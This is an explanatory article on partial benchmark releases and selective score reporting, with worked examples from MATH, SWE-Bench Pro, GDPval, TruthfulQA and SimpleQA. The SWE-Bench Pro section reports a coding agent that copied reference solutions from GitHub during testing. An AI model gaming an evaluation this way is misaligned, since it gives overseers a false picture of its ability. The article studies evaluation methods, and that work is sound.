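# Partial benchmark releases and selective subset reporting in AI safety evaluation

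## What makes up a benchmark score, and which parts can be missing?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for an AI model, along with a method for judging whether the model handled them correctly. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmark scores to compare models and to support claims about them, such as that a model is good at mathematics or rarely states falsehoods. Some of these claims directly concern safety. For example, a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm with biology or cyberattacks. Developers publish many scores in system cards, which are reports released with new models that include their safety test results.

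A score is often based on only part of a benchmark. One cause is a partial release, in which the benchmark's authors publish it without some of its questions, answers or software. Another is selective reporting, in which someone publishes only some of the results they obtained or could have obtained. The term applies whatever the motive, so it covers a developer who leaves out ten broken questions as well as one who hides a bad result. Either practice can damage comparability, the condition that differences between scores come from the models and not from the tests.

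### The parts behind one number

Suppose a university group writes Dose-100, a benchmark of 100 questions about the safe use of common medicines. Each question is an item, the general term for one question, prompt or task in a benchmark. One item is "How much paracetamol may a healthy adult take, and how often?" The group's reference answer is up to 1 gram at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than 4 grams a day.

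The group may divide its items into splits, which serve different purposes. For example, it could publish 60 items for anyone to practise on and keep 40 for testing. If it withholds those 40 from developers and the public, they form a held-out split. Groups usually do this to avoid contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's items or answers appear in a model's training data. A subset is any selection of items that a score covers, whoever chose them.

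Software called the harness then puts the items to the model, gives it any tools it needs and collects the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from January 2026, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the whole test, from the agent harness or scaffold, which lets a model work through a task over many steps. Dose-100 needs only a trivial harness, since the model reads one question and writes one reply.

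The harness, or scaffold, can change a model's score on a coding benchmark substantially. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Among models listed with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 78 tasks, or 15.6 percentage points. Part of that gap is probably noise or later adjustments, because repeat entries of the same model in the same scaffold also differed, by a median of 27 tasks. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) finds a larger role for the model. Where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in coding ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even on the lower estimates, the score reflects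 both the model and the scaffold.

The next component is the grader, which decides whether an answer counts as correct, harmful or successful. It can be a rule written in code, another AI model with instructions, or a person. Code is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but as Anthropic notes, it tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A model handles free text better, but its verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human judgement. The Dose-100 group uses a model and instructs it to fail any answer that could take a patient over the daily limit.

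Finally, a rule has to turn the 100 verdicts into one number. Dose-100 uses accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Other rules are possible if the harness tries each item several times. Anthropic describes two: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

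Safety benchmarks have their own scoring rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a grader counts at least one response as a successful jailbreak, so more attempts per request can raise the rate but not lower it. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers falsely, but benchmarks divide the number of false answers by different totals. Suppose a model answers 80 Dose-100 items correctly and 10 falsely, and declines to answer the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all items, 11% of the items it answered, or 50% of the items it didn't get right.

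The model's developer now downloads Dose-100, runs all 100 items through the group's harness, applies the group's grader and counts 80 correct answers. It reports "Dose-100: 80%" in the system card. This is a first-party result because the developer tested its own model. If anyone else had run the test, the result would be third-party. Nothing is missing from the score, but readers of the card have to take that on trust.

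### Three omissions, one published number

The same model can end up with a different line in the system card if one part of the benchmark drops out.

**An unreleased grader.** The group publishes every item and reference answer but not its grader, so the developer has to write a replacement. Suppose the developer's staff write a short program that checks only for the right single dose. The answer "1 gram every two hours" now passes, though a patient who followed it would take 12 grams in a day. If all ten of the model's false answers are of this sort, the developer counts 90 correct and reports 90%. The score covers every item but uses a different standard of correctness from the group's.

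*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, since a model may need a different prompt to show what it can do. By that standard, an unreleased grader is a bigger obstacle to comparison than an unusual prompt.

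**A withheld split.** Here the group publishes 60 items with the grader and holds back 40. The developer can run only the public items, and the model gets 54 of them right, which is again 90%. It would have got 26 of the 40 held-out items right, or 65%, perhaps because its training data included some of the public questions. The group chose to withhold the items, and the developer controls only how the score is labeled. "90% on the public split of Dose-100" would be accurate, but readers could take "Dose-100: 90%" to mean that the model took the whole test. The group could offer to run the hidden items itself, which would make a full score possible, though outsiders still could not inspect the hidden questions.

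**A dropped subset.** This time the group releases everything, but the developer leaves out the 20 items about interactions between medicines. The developer may have a good reason, perhaps that those items assume a lookup tool its product lacks. The model gets 72 of the remaining 80 items right, which is also 90%. It would have got 8 of the 20 dropped items right. Whoever reports the score decides alone what to leave out, and the score now measures only knowledge of medicines taken one at a time.

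| What is missing | Who made the choice | Correct answers | Published score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 80 of 100 | 80% | All items, by the authors' standard |
| Grader | The authors withheld it; the developer wrote a substitute | 90 of 100 | 90% | All items, by a looser standard |
| Held-out split | The authors | 54 of 60 | 90% | Public items only |
| Dropped subset | The developer | 72 of 80 | 90% | Items on single medicines only |

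A competing model that scores 85% on the full test would look five points worse than this one, although its full-test score is five points higher. The changes in this invented example all raise the score, but a score can also fall if a replacement grader is too strict or a developer drops items that its model would have found easy.

### What a reader can see

How much an omission misleads depends on what the developer reports with the score. In an announced omission, the developer states what is missing and why, as in "72 of 80; we left out the 20 interaction items because our product has no lookup tool." A reader can then calculate that the full score would be 72% if the model had failed all the dropped items and 92% if it had passed them all. The same calculation for the withheld split gives a range from 54% to 94%. A reader can't calculate such a range for a replacement grader, even an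 announced one, because a different grader could have changed any of the 100 verdicts. The reader would need to see the model's answers.

An omission is unexplained when the developer discloses it without giving a reason, for example by writing only "72 of 80". The range still holds, but the reader cannot tell whether the missing items were broken, unsuitable or embarrassing to the developer.

Readers usually cannot tell from a score alone whether items were left out. "Dose-100: 90%" could mean 90 of 100 items, 54 of 60 or 72 of 80. Arithmetic occasionally reveals an omission. With one attempt and one pass-or-fail verdict per item, 100 items cannot produce a score of 87.5%, though they can produce any whole-number percentage.

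A developer can also leave out a whole benchmark, and readers can easily misread the gap. Evaluation Cards, a public database of reported benchmark results, advises policymakers to read a blank as "not reported" and never as evidence of safety. It describes a company's score on a safety benchmark as "a claim, not an audited fact".

### When "MATH" means MATH-500

With real benchmarks, such as MATH, one name can cover several tests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A rule-based program compares the model's final answer, which must be inside a marked box, with the reference answer. It treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignores spaces and accepts the factors of a polynomial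 in any order.

Even the original MATH paper includes a score on a small subset. Hendrycks and colleagues report in the introduction that a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on MATH. They explain later that each human participant worked on 20 randomly chosen problems, so the 90% represents 18 correct answers.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. They needed more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training data and kept 500 for testing. They picked the 500 uniformly at random and showed that the mix of subjects and difficulty levels matched that of the full test. Other testers adopted the same 500 problems under the name MATH-500. *MATH Level 5*, a subset made by the research group Epoch AI,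 contains the 1,324 hardest problems in the test set. Epoch AI selected them because they were not yet saturated, meaning that current models still scored far enough below full marks for the scores to distinguish between them.

A model's score on a random subset of a benchmark estimates its score on the whole. If a model would get about 77% on all 5,000 problems, its score on a random 500 should be within about 3.5 points of that 19 times out of 20. A subset of the hardest problems doesn't provide such an estimate, because nearly any model should score lower on it than on the full test.

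The results table in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results, has one column headed "MATH", in which the May 2024 version of GPT-4o has 76.6 and the later model o1 has 96.4. OpenAI states in a footnote that it tested o1 and all later models on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, and earlier models on MATH. The omission is announced, but anyone who sees the column copied without the footnote will miss it. It probably does little harm here, since chance in the choice of 500 problems cannot explain a gap of almost 20 points, though it could explain a gap of three. In another footnote, OpenAI discloses a small change to the part of the grader that recognises answers on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, but does not give the effect on the scores.

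Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, the paper behind the database, propose to replace the bare benchmark name with a path of five steps:

- The family is a group of related benchmarks, such as everything that descends from MATH.
- The composite is a collection that presents several benchmarks together. Not every benchmark belongs to one.
- The benchmark is one test with a defined set of items and a scoring method.
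- The split is a part of that benchmark. Reuel and colleagues use the word more loosely than the definition above, for any subcategory, such as the algebra problems in MATH.
- The metric is the scoring rule, for example accuracy or pass@1.

Their example is the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The family is MATH, and the composite is the set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models independently of their developers. The benchmark is actually MATH-500, the split is labeled "advanced-math", and the metric is accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists 99.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. That is equivalent to missing three problems out of 500, and it doesn't show how the model would do on the other 4,500.

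For Dose-100, a full path would reveal the withheld split, because the reporter would have to write "public" where the card gave only a name. It would reveal the looser grader only if the reporter listed it as a separate metric, and the dropped interaction items only if the reporter listed them as a separate subset.

Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. They think differences in setup are the likely cause, but this is hard to confirm because 96.5% of the results in their audit lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists possible differences, including the prompt, the scoring method, and the company whose servers the tester uses to access the model.

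## Why do benchmark authors withhold questions or grading code, and does it work?

Dose-100, an invented benchmark, kept 40 questions secret so that models could not learn the answers in training. Real benchmark authors also withhold material to prevent this contamination, or because the material is dangerous, they don't own it, it is worth money, or supporting it costs too much. What outsiders lose depends on which part the authors withhold.

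### Five reasons for a partial release

To prevent contamination, some benchmark authors withhold both questions and answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps some of its safety prompts private. Others publish the questions and withhold only the answers. Testers of CritPt, a science benchmark, use an official grading server, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. When the answers are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the server rejected a good answer. If the questions are secret too, they also can't look for ambiguous or trivial ones.

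Dangerous-capability evaluations raise a different problem, because the test material can itself do harm. Suppose the Dose-100 group wrote a companion test about which medicines kill in combination and leave little trace. The reference answers would amount to instructions for poisoning someone, and a detailed grader would be nearly as bad because it has to list what a correct answer contains. Publication could also spoil the test, because a model trained on the answers would gain the knowledge that worried the group. The group would therefore have to withhold almost everything. Unless it gave outsiders access under a confidentiality agreement, they could not judge whether the questions were hard or whether a web search would answer them, and what the score means for safety depends on both.

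Authors may also lack the right to publish. A coding benchmark consists largely of other people's software, which its authors need a licence to distribute. Without one, they have to withhold the task and the code it runs on, so outsiders can't run the test and have only the authors' scores.

Commercial value often overlaps with ownership, since a start-up's private code may be its main product, but a benchmark can be valuable too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a task takes a professional almost nine hours on average and is worth $391 at median wages. At that rate the whole set is worth about $517,000, not counting the roughly five human reviews that each task received. OpenAI released 220 tasks, which it calls the gold subset. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain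 in their account of the release why the other 1,100 stayed private, so cost is only a possible motive. Outsiders can't check whether the released tasks are typical, but the published averages suggest that they are slightly longer than the full set (9.5 hours against 8.6) and slightly harder (3.32 against 3.20 on a five-point scale).

Finally, a released benchmark needs upkeep. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging suspected faults in one set of 731 coding tasks. Two common agent harnesses would not install on some tasks until the team patched them. Authors without that budget may publish the questions but not the code. Outsiders then have to write their own grader or harness, which makes results harder to compare.

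### SWE-Bench Pro and its three splits

SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, combines several of these reasons. Its publisher is Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. An AI agent receives a codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and then writes a change to the code, called a patch. Tests that the agent can't see decide whether the patch works. It has to pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided the 1,865 tasks by where the code came from:

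| Split | Tasks | Codebases | Source of the code | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from start-ups | Scores only |

Outsiders therefore have no access to about 61% of the tasks. (The commercial split is also held out in the sense defined earlier, but "held-out" here means the 858 tasks that Scale AI calls by that name.)

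The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which let anyone copy and modify the code if they share the result on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this condition to discourage developers of proprietary models from training on the code. It may well, but a licence can't keep code out of a training set. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested could have memorized the public projects and their fixes, which are older than the models. The commercial split is better protected because its code was never public. Scale AI bought the code from the start-ups and says it can't release it for legal reasons.

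Deng and colleagues give scores on both the public and the commercial split for six model configurations. The public runs had limits of 50 turns (steps by the agent) and $2 in cost. The paper does not list separate limits for the commercial runs.

| Model | Public (731 tasks) | Commercial (276 tasks) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
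| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

GPT-5 led on public code, while Claude Opus 4.1 moved from third place to first on commercial code. Claude's commercial lead of 2.1 points amounts to about six tasks, and the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. GPT-5's public lead of 3.2 points is also within its margin of about 4 points. The scores therefore don't establish which model was better on either split, or that the better model changed between them.

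Newer scores offer a somewhat clearer case. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied both of Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both, with 61.5% on the public split and 51.5% on the private commercial one. GPT-5.4 came second on public code with 59.1% but fourth on commercial code with 43.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth on public code with 51.9% and second on commercial code with 47.1%. GPT-5.4's 7.2-point lead over Claude on public code is too large to put down to chance, but Claude's 3.7-point lead on commercial code could be chance. The safest reading is that GPT-5.4's advantage on public code did not carry over to commercial code. Even this calls for some caution, because the difference between the two models' drops from public to commercial code only just exceeds its margin of error, and searching a long table for the most striking pair of models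 will usually turn up a contrast like this.

### What a gap between public and private scores can show

A model that has memorized public items should do worse on private ones, so a gap between the two scores can be a sign of contamination. The strength of that evidence depends on how the authors split the items. The model in the Dose-100 example got 90% of the public questions right and would have got 65% of the secret ones. If the group had divided its questions at random, the two sets would be about equally hard, and a 25-point gap would be strong evidence that the model had an unfair advantage on the public set. Scale AI did not divide its tasks at random. Its commercial tasks come from a different kind of software, so a gap could have several other causes.

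The simplest explanation for the lower commercial scores is that the commercial tasks are harder. Deng and colleagues favor this explanation and attribute the low scores to the difficulty of navigating company codebases. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the leaderboard page from the same company, instead presents the drop as a more realistic measure of how well models generalize to code they haven't seen. Both could be right, and the scores can't distinguish between them. All six configurations did worse on the commercial split, which harder tasks would explain. But widespread contamination could produce the same pattern by raising every model's public score, since developers train on much of the same public web. A much larger drop for one model than for its peers would be stronger evidence of contamination, but none of these six clearly had one. The only differences between drops that exceed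 their margins of error involve GPT-4o, which had little room to fall because it started at 4.9%.

Test conditions can also create or inflate a gap. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public split, from a run with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. Deng and colleagues report 17.6% for the same model on the same tasks under tighter limits. Morph's table places the 42.7% next to the commercial score of 9.1%, so the model appears to lose almost 34 points on private code. The drop is 8.5 points using the paper's own figures, so about three-quarters of the apparent fall comes from the choice of public run.

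A coding agent may also look up the answer during the test. Unlike contamination, this doesn't happen in training, but it produces the same pattern because only the public tasks have solutions online. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks equal 15.6 points on the public split, about as much as GPT-5.4 lost between the public and commercial leaderboards. There is no evidence that GPT-5.4 cheated in this way, but lookup alone can evidently produce a gap of that size.

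Faulty items are another possible cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. In one, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with a single space, while the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro. If the commercial split contains more tasks like this one, every model's score on it will be too low. Other faults raise scores, such as tests so weak that an incomplete patch passes.

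Outsiders could find these faults only because they could read the public tasks. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, later repaired 391 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Public access also let the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, run models from different developers in the same harness. Nobody outside Scale AI can do any of this for the two private splits without the company's help.

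Comparing the public and held-out splits would be more informative than the comparison with commercial code. Deng and colleagues built the held-out split to mirror the public one, using different projects with the same kind of licence, so that they could later test for overfitting. A model is overfitted when it, or its developer's tuning, has become too closely fitted to the published tasks. But a model that had memorized open-source code in general could do equally well on both splits, because the held-out projects are also on the public web and only Scale AI's selection of tasks is secret.

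Scale Labs says it will not publish held-out results on its public leaderboards, so only Scale AI can use the split to check for overfitting. With faulty tasks removed and internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired public tasks. The model couldn't have looked up solutions during the test, but memorization in training might explain part of the score. A result on comparable unpublished tasks would help show how much.

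### GDPval and its outside graders

OpenAI's headline GDPval results cover the same 220 tasks that it released, so outsiders can test models on the tasks behind the published score. The grading is harder for them to reproduce. In the official procedure, people who work in the relevant occupation look at the request and its reference files, then rank two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with a human expert's. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original tests, with 47.6%.

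Few outsiders could afford to repeat this grading. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's first review of a task costs $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000, or somewhat less if repeat reviews are faster.

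OpenAI therefore offers an automated grader, based on GPT-5, as an online service. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two experts. The measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and picking winners by coin toss would score 50%. The grader's improvement over chance is therefore about three-quarters of a second expert's. OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, some because they require internet access or software that the grader can't run. The grader also agrees less well with experts about work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers, which is a drawback in a tool for comparing OpenAI's models with competitors'.

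Artificial Analysis built its own procedure for the same 220 tasks. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs every model in the same harness, with web browsing and a command line. A panel of AI judges compares pairs of submissions without seeing which model wrote them. Artificial Analysis uses the verdicts to compute Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other.

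| | OpenAI's expert grading | OpenAI's automated grader | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Professionals in the occupation | A model based on GPT-5 | A panel of AI judges |
| Standard of comparison | A human expert's work | A human expert's work | Other models' work |
| Tasks graded | 220 | 208 | 220 |
| Result | Share of wins and ties | Share of wins and ties | Elo rating |

Expert grading, the official procedure, estimates how often a model's work is as good as a professional's. An Elo rating ranks models against each other. Artificial Analysis fixes its Elo scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so a new model's rating of 1800 would not show how it compares with a human. Expert grading is therefore the better way to find out whether AI can do professional work.

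The outside procedure has one advantage for ranking models, because OpenAI's official scores compare products as well as models. OpenAI gave its own models web search and a code tool, but it ran Claude through Claude's user interface to use a file-creation feature there, which probably helped Claude show what it could do. The judges in GDPval-AA may have their own biases, and a panel reduces any one judge's influence but does not remove errors the judges share.

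### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) concluded that hiding test data doesn't appear to prevent saturation, so secrecy may not extend a benchmark's useful life. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones.

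Their saturation index is based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. They divide this gap by its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are well separated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

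Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error in their saturation index as if a benchmark with n items had only √n, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items in the formula, the index would be 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items across their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the use of √n. This choice should affect the comparison between public and private benchmarks less, because that comparison depends mainly on the ranking.

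A more basic weakness of that comparison is that only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy makes no difference and 29 of the 60 are highly saturated, four benchmarks picked at random would all fall outside that group about 6% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated, the difference in counts would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues also compared the index values, which provide a little more information, but four cases are still too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. They write that the result rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but it would be more accurate to say that they found no support for it. Their advice that authors should not rely on secrecy alone is reasonable either way, since models whose abilities really improve will eventually saturate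 a secret test too.

The study also measures saturation rather than contamination, so it doesn't test the main reason for secrecy, which is to prevent contamination. A benchmark can saturate without contamination if several models have mastered the task. Contamination can even lower the saturation index if one developer's model has memorized the answers and pulls ahead of the rest, because this widens the gap at the top.

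The index is a poor guide to public-private gaps, as SWE-Bench Pro illustrates. The same five models lead both leaderboards that Morph copied, and each scores 5 to 16 points lower on the commercial split than on the public one. The index calculated from those scores is 0.27 for both splits.

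## What gets reported when a hallucination benchmark cannot be fully rerun?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Most hallucination benchmarks let the model answer in its own words, so they depend heavily on a grader to decide whether each answer is true. When the usual automated grader for TruthfulQA became unavailable, researchers had to find substitutes, even though all the questions were public.

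### How TruthfulQA lost its grader

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) presented 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They wanted to catch imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they were common in its training text. They tried draft questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and removed those it reliably answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380 but didn't test them on the model.

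In the main task, a model writes a full-sentence answer. For their main results, Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, including "I don't know". A model could therefore have scored 100% by declining every question, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on a sample of 250 questions.

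Human judging is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also built an automated grader, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning a smaller GPT-3 model on about 22,000 answers labeled true or false. GPT-judge matched the human verdict on 90% to 96% of the answers from models left out of its training. Using it on TruthfulQA was standard practice by January 2024, according to *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024), a survey of research on explaining language models.

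Researchers could not download GPT-judge because OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers. Lin and colleagues released the training data, and others used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to make a copy, as described in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). The copies may have differed. The survey gives the grader's size as 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Lin and colleagues used a model with 6.7 billion.

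OpenAI then shut down the original GPT-3 models, so researchers still knew how to train GPT-judge but no longer had the model it was built from. *TruthFlow* (2025), a paper on making models more truthful, gives this as its reason for using GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 was told to judge each answer against TruthfulQA's true and false reference answers. As with the substitute grader for Dose-100, the grading standard changed although the benchmark kept its name and questions.

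Changing the grader could change a score substantially. If two graders are each right 95% of the time, but one errs only by passing false answers and the other only by failing true ones, their scores for the same model will differ by 10 points. The gap is usually smaller because some errors cancel, and GPT-4 may well be the better judge. It is reasonable to compare two methods graded with the same GPT-4 prompt, but much riskier to compare a GPT-4 score with a GPT-judge score from 2022. Anyone who saved the old answers could have GPT-4 grade them again.

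Open graders avoid a repeat of the problem, because a tester who keeps a copy can still run it after its maker stops supporting it. One example is a truthfulness judge based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and listed by the hosting company Featherless. According to Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multi truth judge*, it takes a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and it works in English, Spanish, Basque, Catalan and Galician. Its scores still can't be compared directly with earlier GPT-judge scores, though, because it is a different grader.

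### From written answers to multiple choice

Many testers avoided needing a judge by using TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which Lin and colleagues had included as a secondary task. The harness separately calculated how likely the model was to produce each reference answer after reading the question, without showing it a list of options. The score was the true answers' share of the total likelihood. A variant called MC1 uses one true answer and four or five false ones, and the model gets the question right if it assigns the true one the highest likelihood.

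Some leaderboards used the multiple-choice version. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* preserves MC1 results for 150 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In aiXamine's *TruthfulQA*, the safety-testing platform describes the whole benchmark as "consisting of multiple-choice questions" and doesn't mention that written answers were once the main task. These two cases don't establish how many leaderboards made the switch, but a reader who learned about TruthfulQA from either one would know only the secondary test.

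Recognizing a true sentence is easier than writing one, and the 94% human score applies only to written answers. A model that scores 94% on multiple choice has therefore not matched the human baseline. Substituting multiple choice for written answers looked fairly harmless in 2021 because Lin and colleagues found that, surprisingly, larger models generally did worse than smaller ones on both tasks.

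Testers later changed the harness as well, and it became common to show the model all the options at once and have it choose one. This created a shortcut, because Lin and colleagues had written many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that a judge could recognize a true or false answer in different wordings. Suppose the question is what antibiotics do to a cold, and the options are "They cure it", "They make it go away", "They clear it up" and "They have no effect". A model can pick the last option without any medical knowledge, because the other three mean the same thing.

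In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark without seeing the questions. Random guessing among five or six options would score 20% at most.

The TruthfulQA team produced a replacement after seeing a draft of Turner's analysis. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) pair one true answer with one false answer for each question. They picked each false answer by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in length and format. Models performed similarly on both versions, so Evans and colleagues think the old results are probably valid. They still recommend the new version because future models may exploit the flaw in the old one.

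Part of their evidence is that nearly all the models scored higher with two options than with the full list. They reason that capable models should have done better with the full list if the extra options had been leaking the answer. This doesn't rule out leakage, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and 20% or less with the full list, so a model could make some use of the shortcut and still score higher on the new version. The result does make it unlikely that the shortcut accounted for most of any strong model's score.

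Two options can also differ in ways unrelated to truth. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA answer pairs, reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. If the openings within a pair are independent, someone who always picks the answer that opens with a negation, and guesses at random when both or neither do, will be right about 60% of the time.

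### Hallucination as a share of what?

TruthfulQA treats "I don't know" as a truthful answer. Later benchmarks usually count abstentions separately, which provides more information but means evaluators must choose which numbers to report. SimpleQA, a 2024 OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, uses a grader that sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI published the questions and the grading instructions, but reporting only one of the three counts can still make the weaker model look better.

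OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives all three counts for two of its small reasoning models. Gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and it abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and it abstained on only 1%. As with Dose-100, the hallucination rate depends on the denominator:

| Measure | Gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
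|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers, out of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 54% (26 of 48) | 76% (75 of 99) |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% (26 of 78) | 99% (75 of 76) |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but does worse on every measure of error, by 22 to 66 points depending on the measure. Even a small penalty for wrong answers is enough to favor gpt-5-thinking-mini. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, it scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points.

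The denominators suit different purposes. A company that plans to ask a model thousands of similar questions would want the share of all questions answered wrongly, which predicts how many false statements its customers will receive. A customer who already has an answer on the screen needs the rate among attempted questions, because the model didn't abstain. The last row describes how the model behaves when it fails to find the right answer, and therefore how well it recognizes the limits of its knowledge. It doesn't show how often users encounter false statements, because a model that rarely fails can have a high rate and still make few errors.

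OpenAI argues that accuracy-only leaderboards encourage developers to build models that guess, because a guess may earn a point and admitting ignorance never does. It proposes changing the main scoreboards to penalize confident errors more than abstentions. It says that adding a few specialist hallucination tests wouldn't be enough, because hundreds of ordinary benchmarks would still reward guessing. The argument is about what developers optimize for, but it also applies to selective reporting. A developer can follow a benchmark's usual practice by publishing only accuracy, and so leave out the figure that would show that its model tends to guess.

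### PersonQA, a test that only OpenAI could run

OpenAI also had an in-house hallucination test, PersonQA, with questions about people. It published scores without the questions, so outsiders had to rely on a short description and a small table. *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (Willison, 2025) quotes both from the system card of April 2025. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. News outlets reported that OpenAI's newer reasoning models hallucinated far more than the older one.

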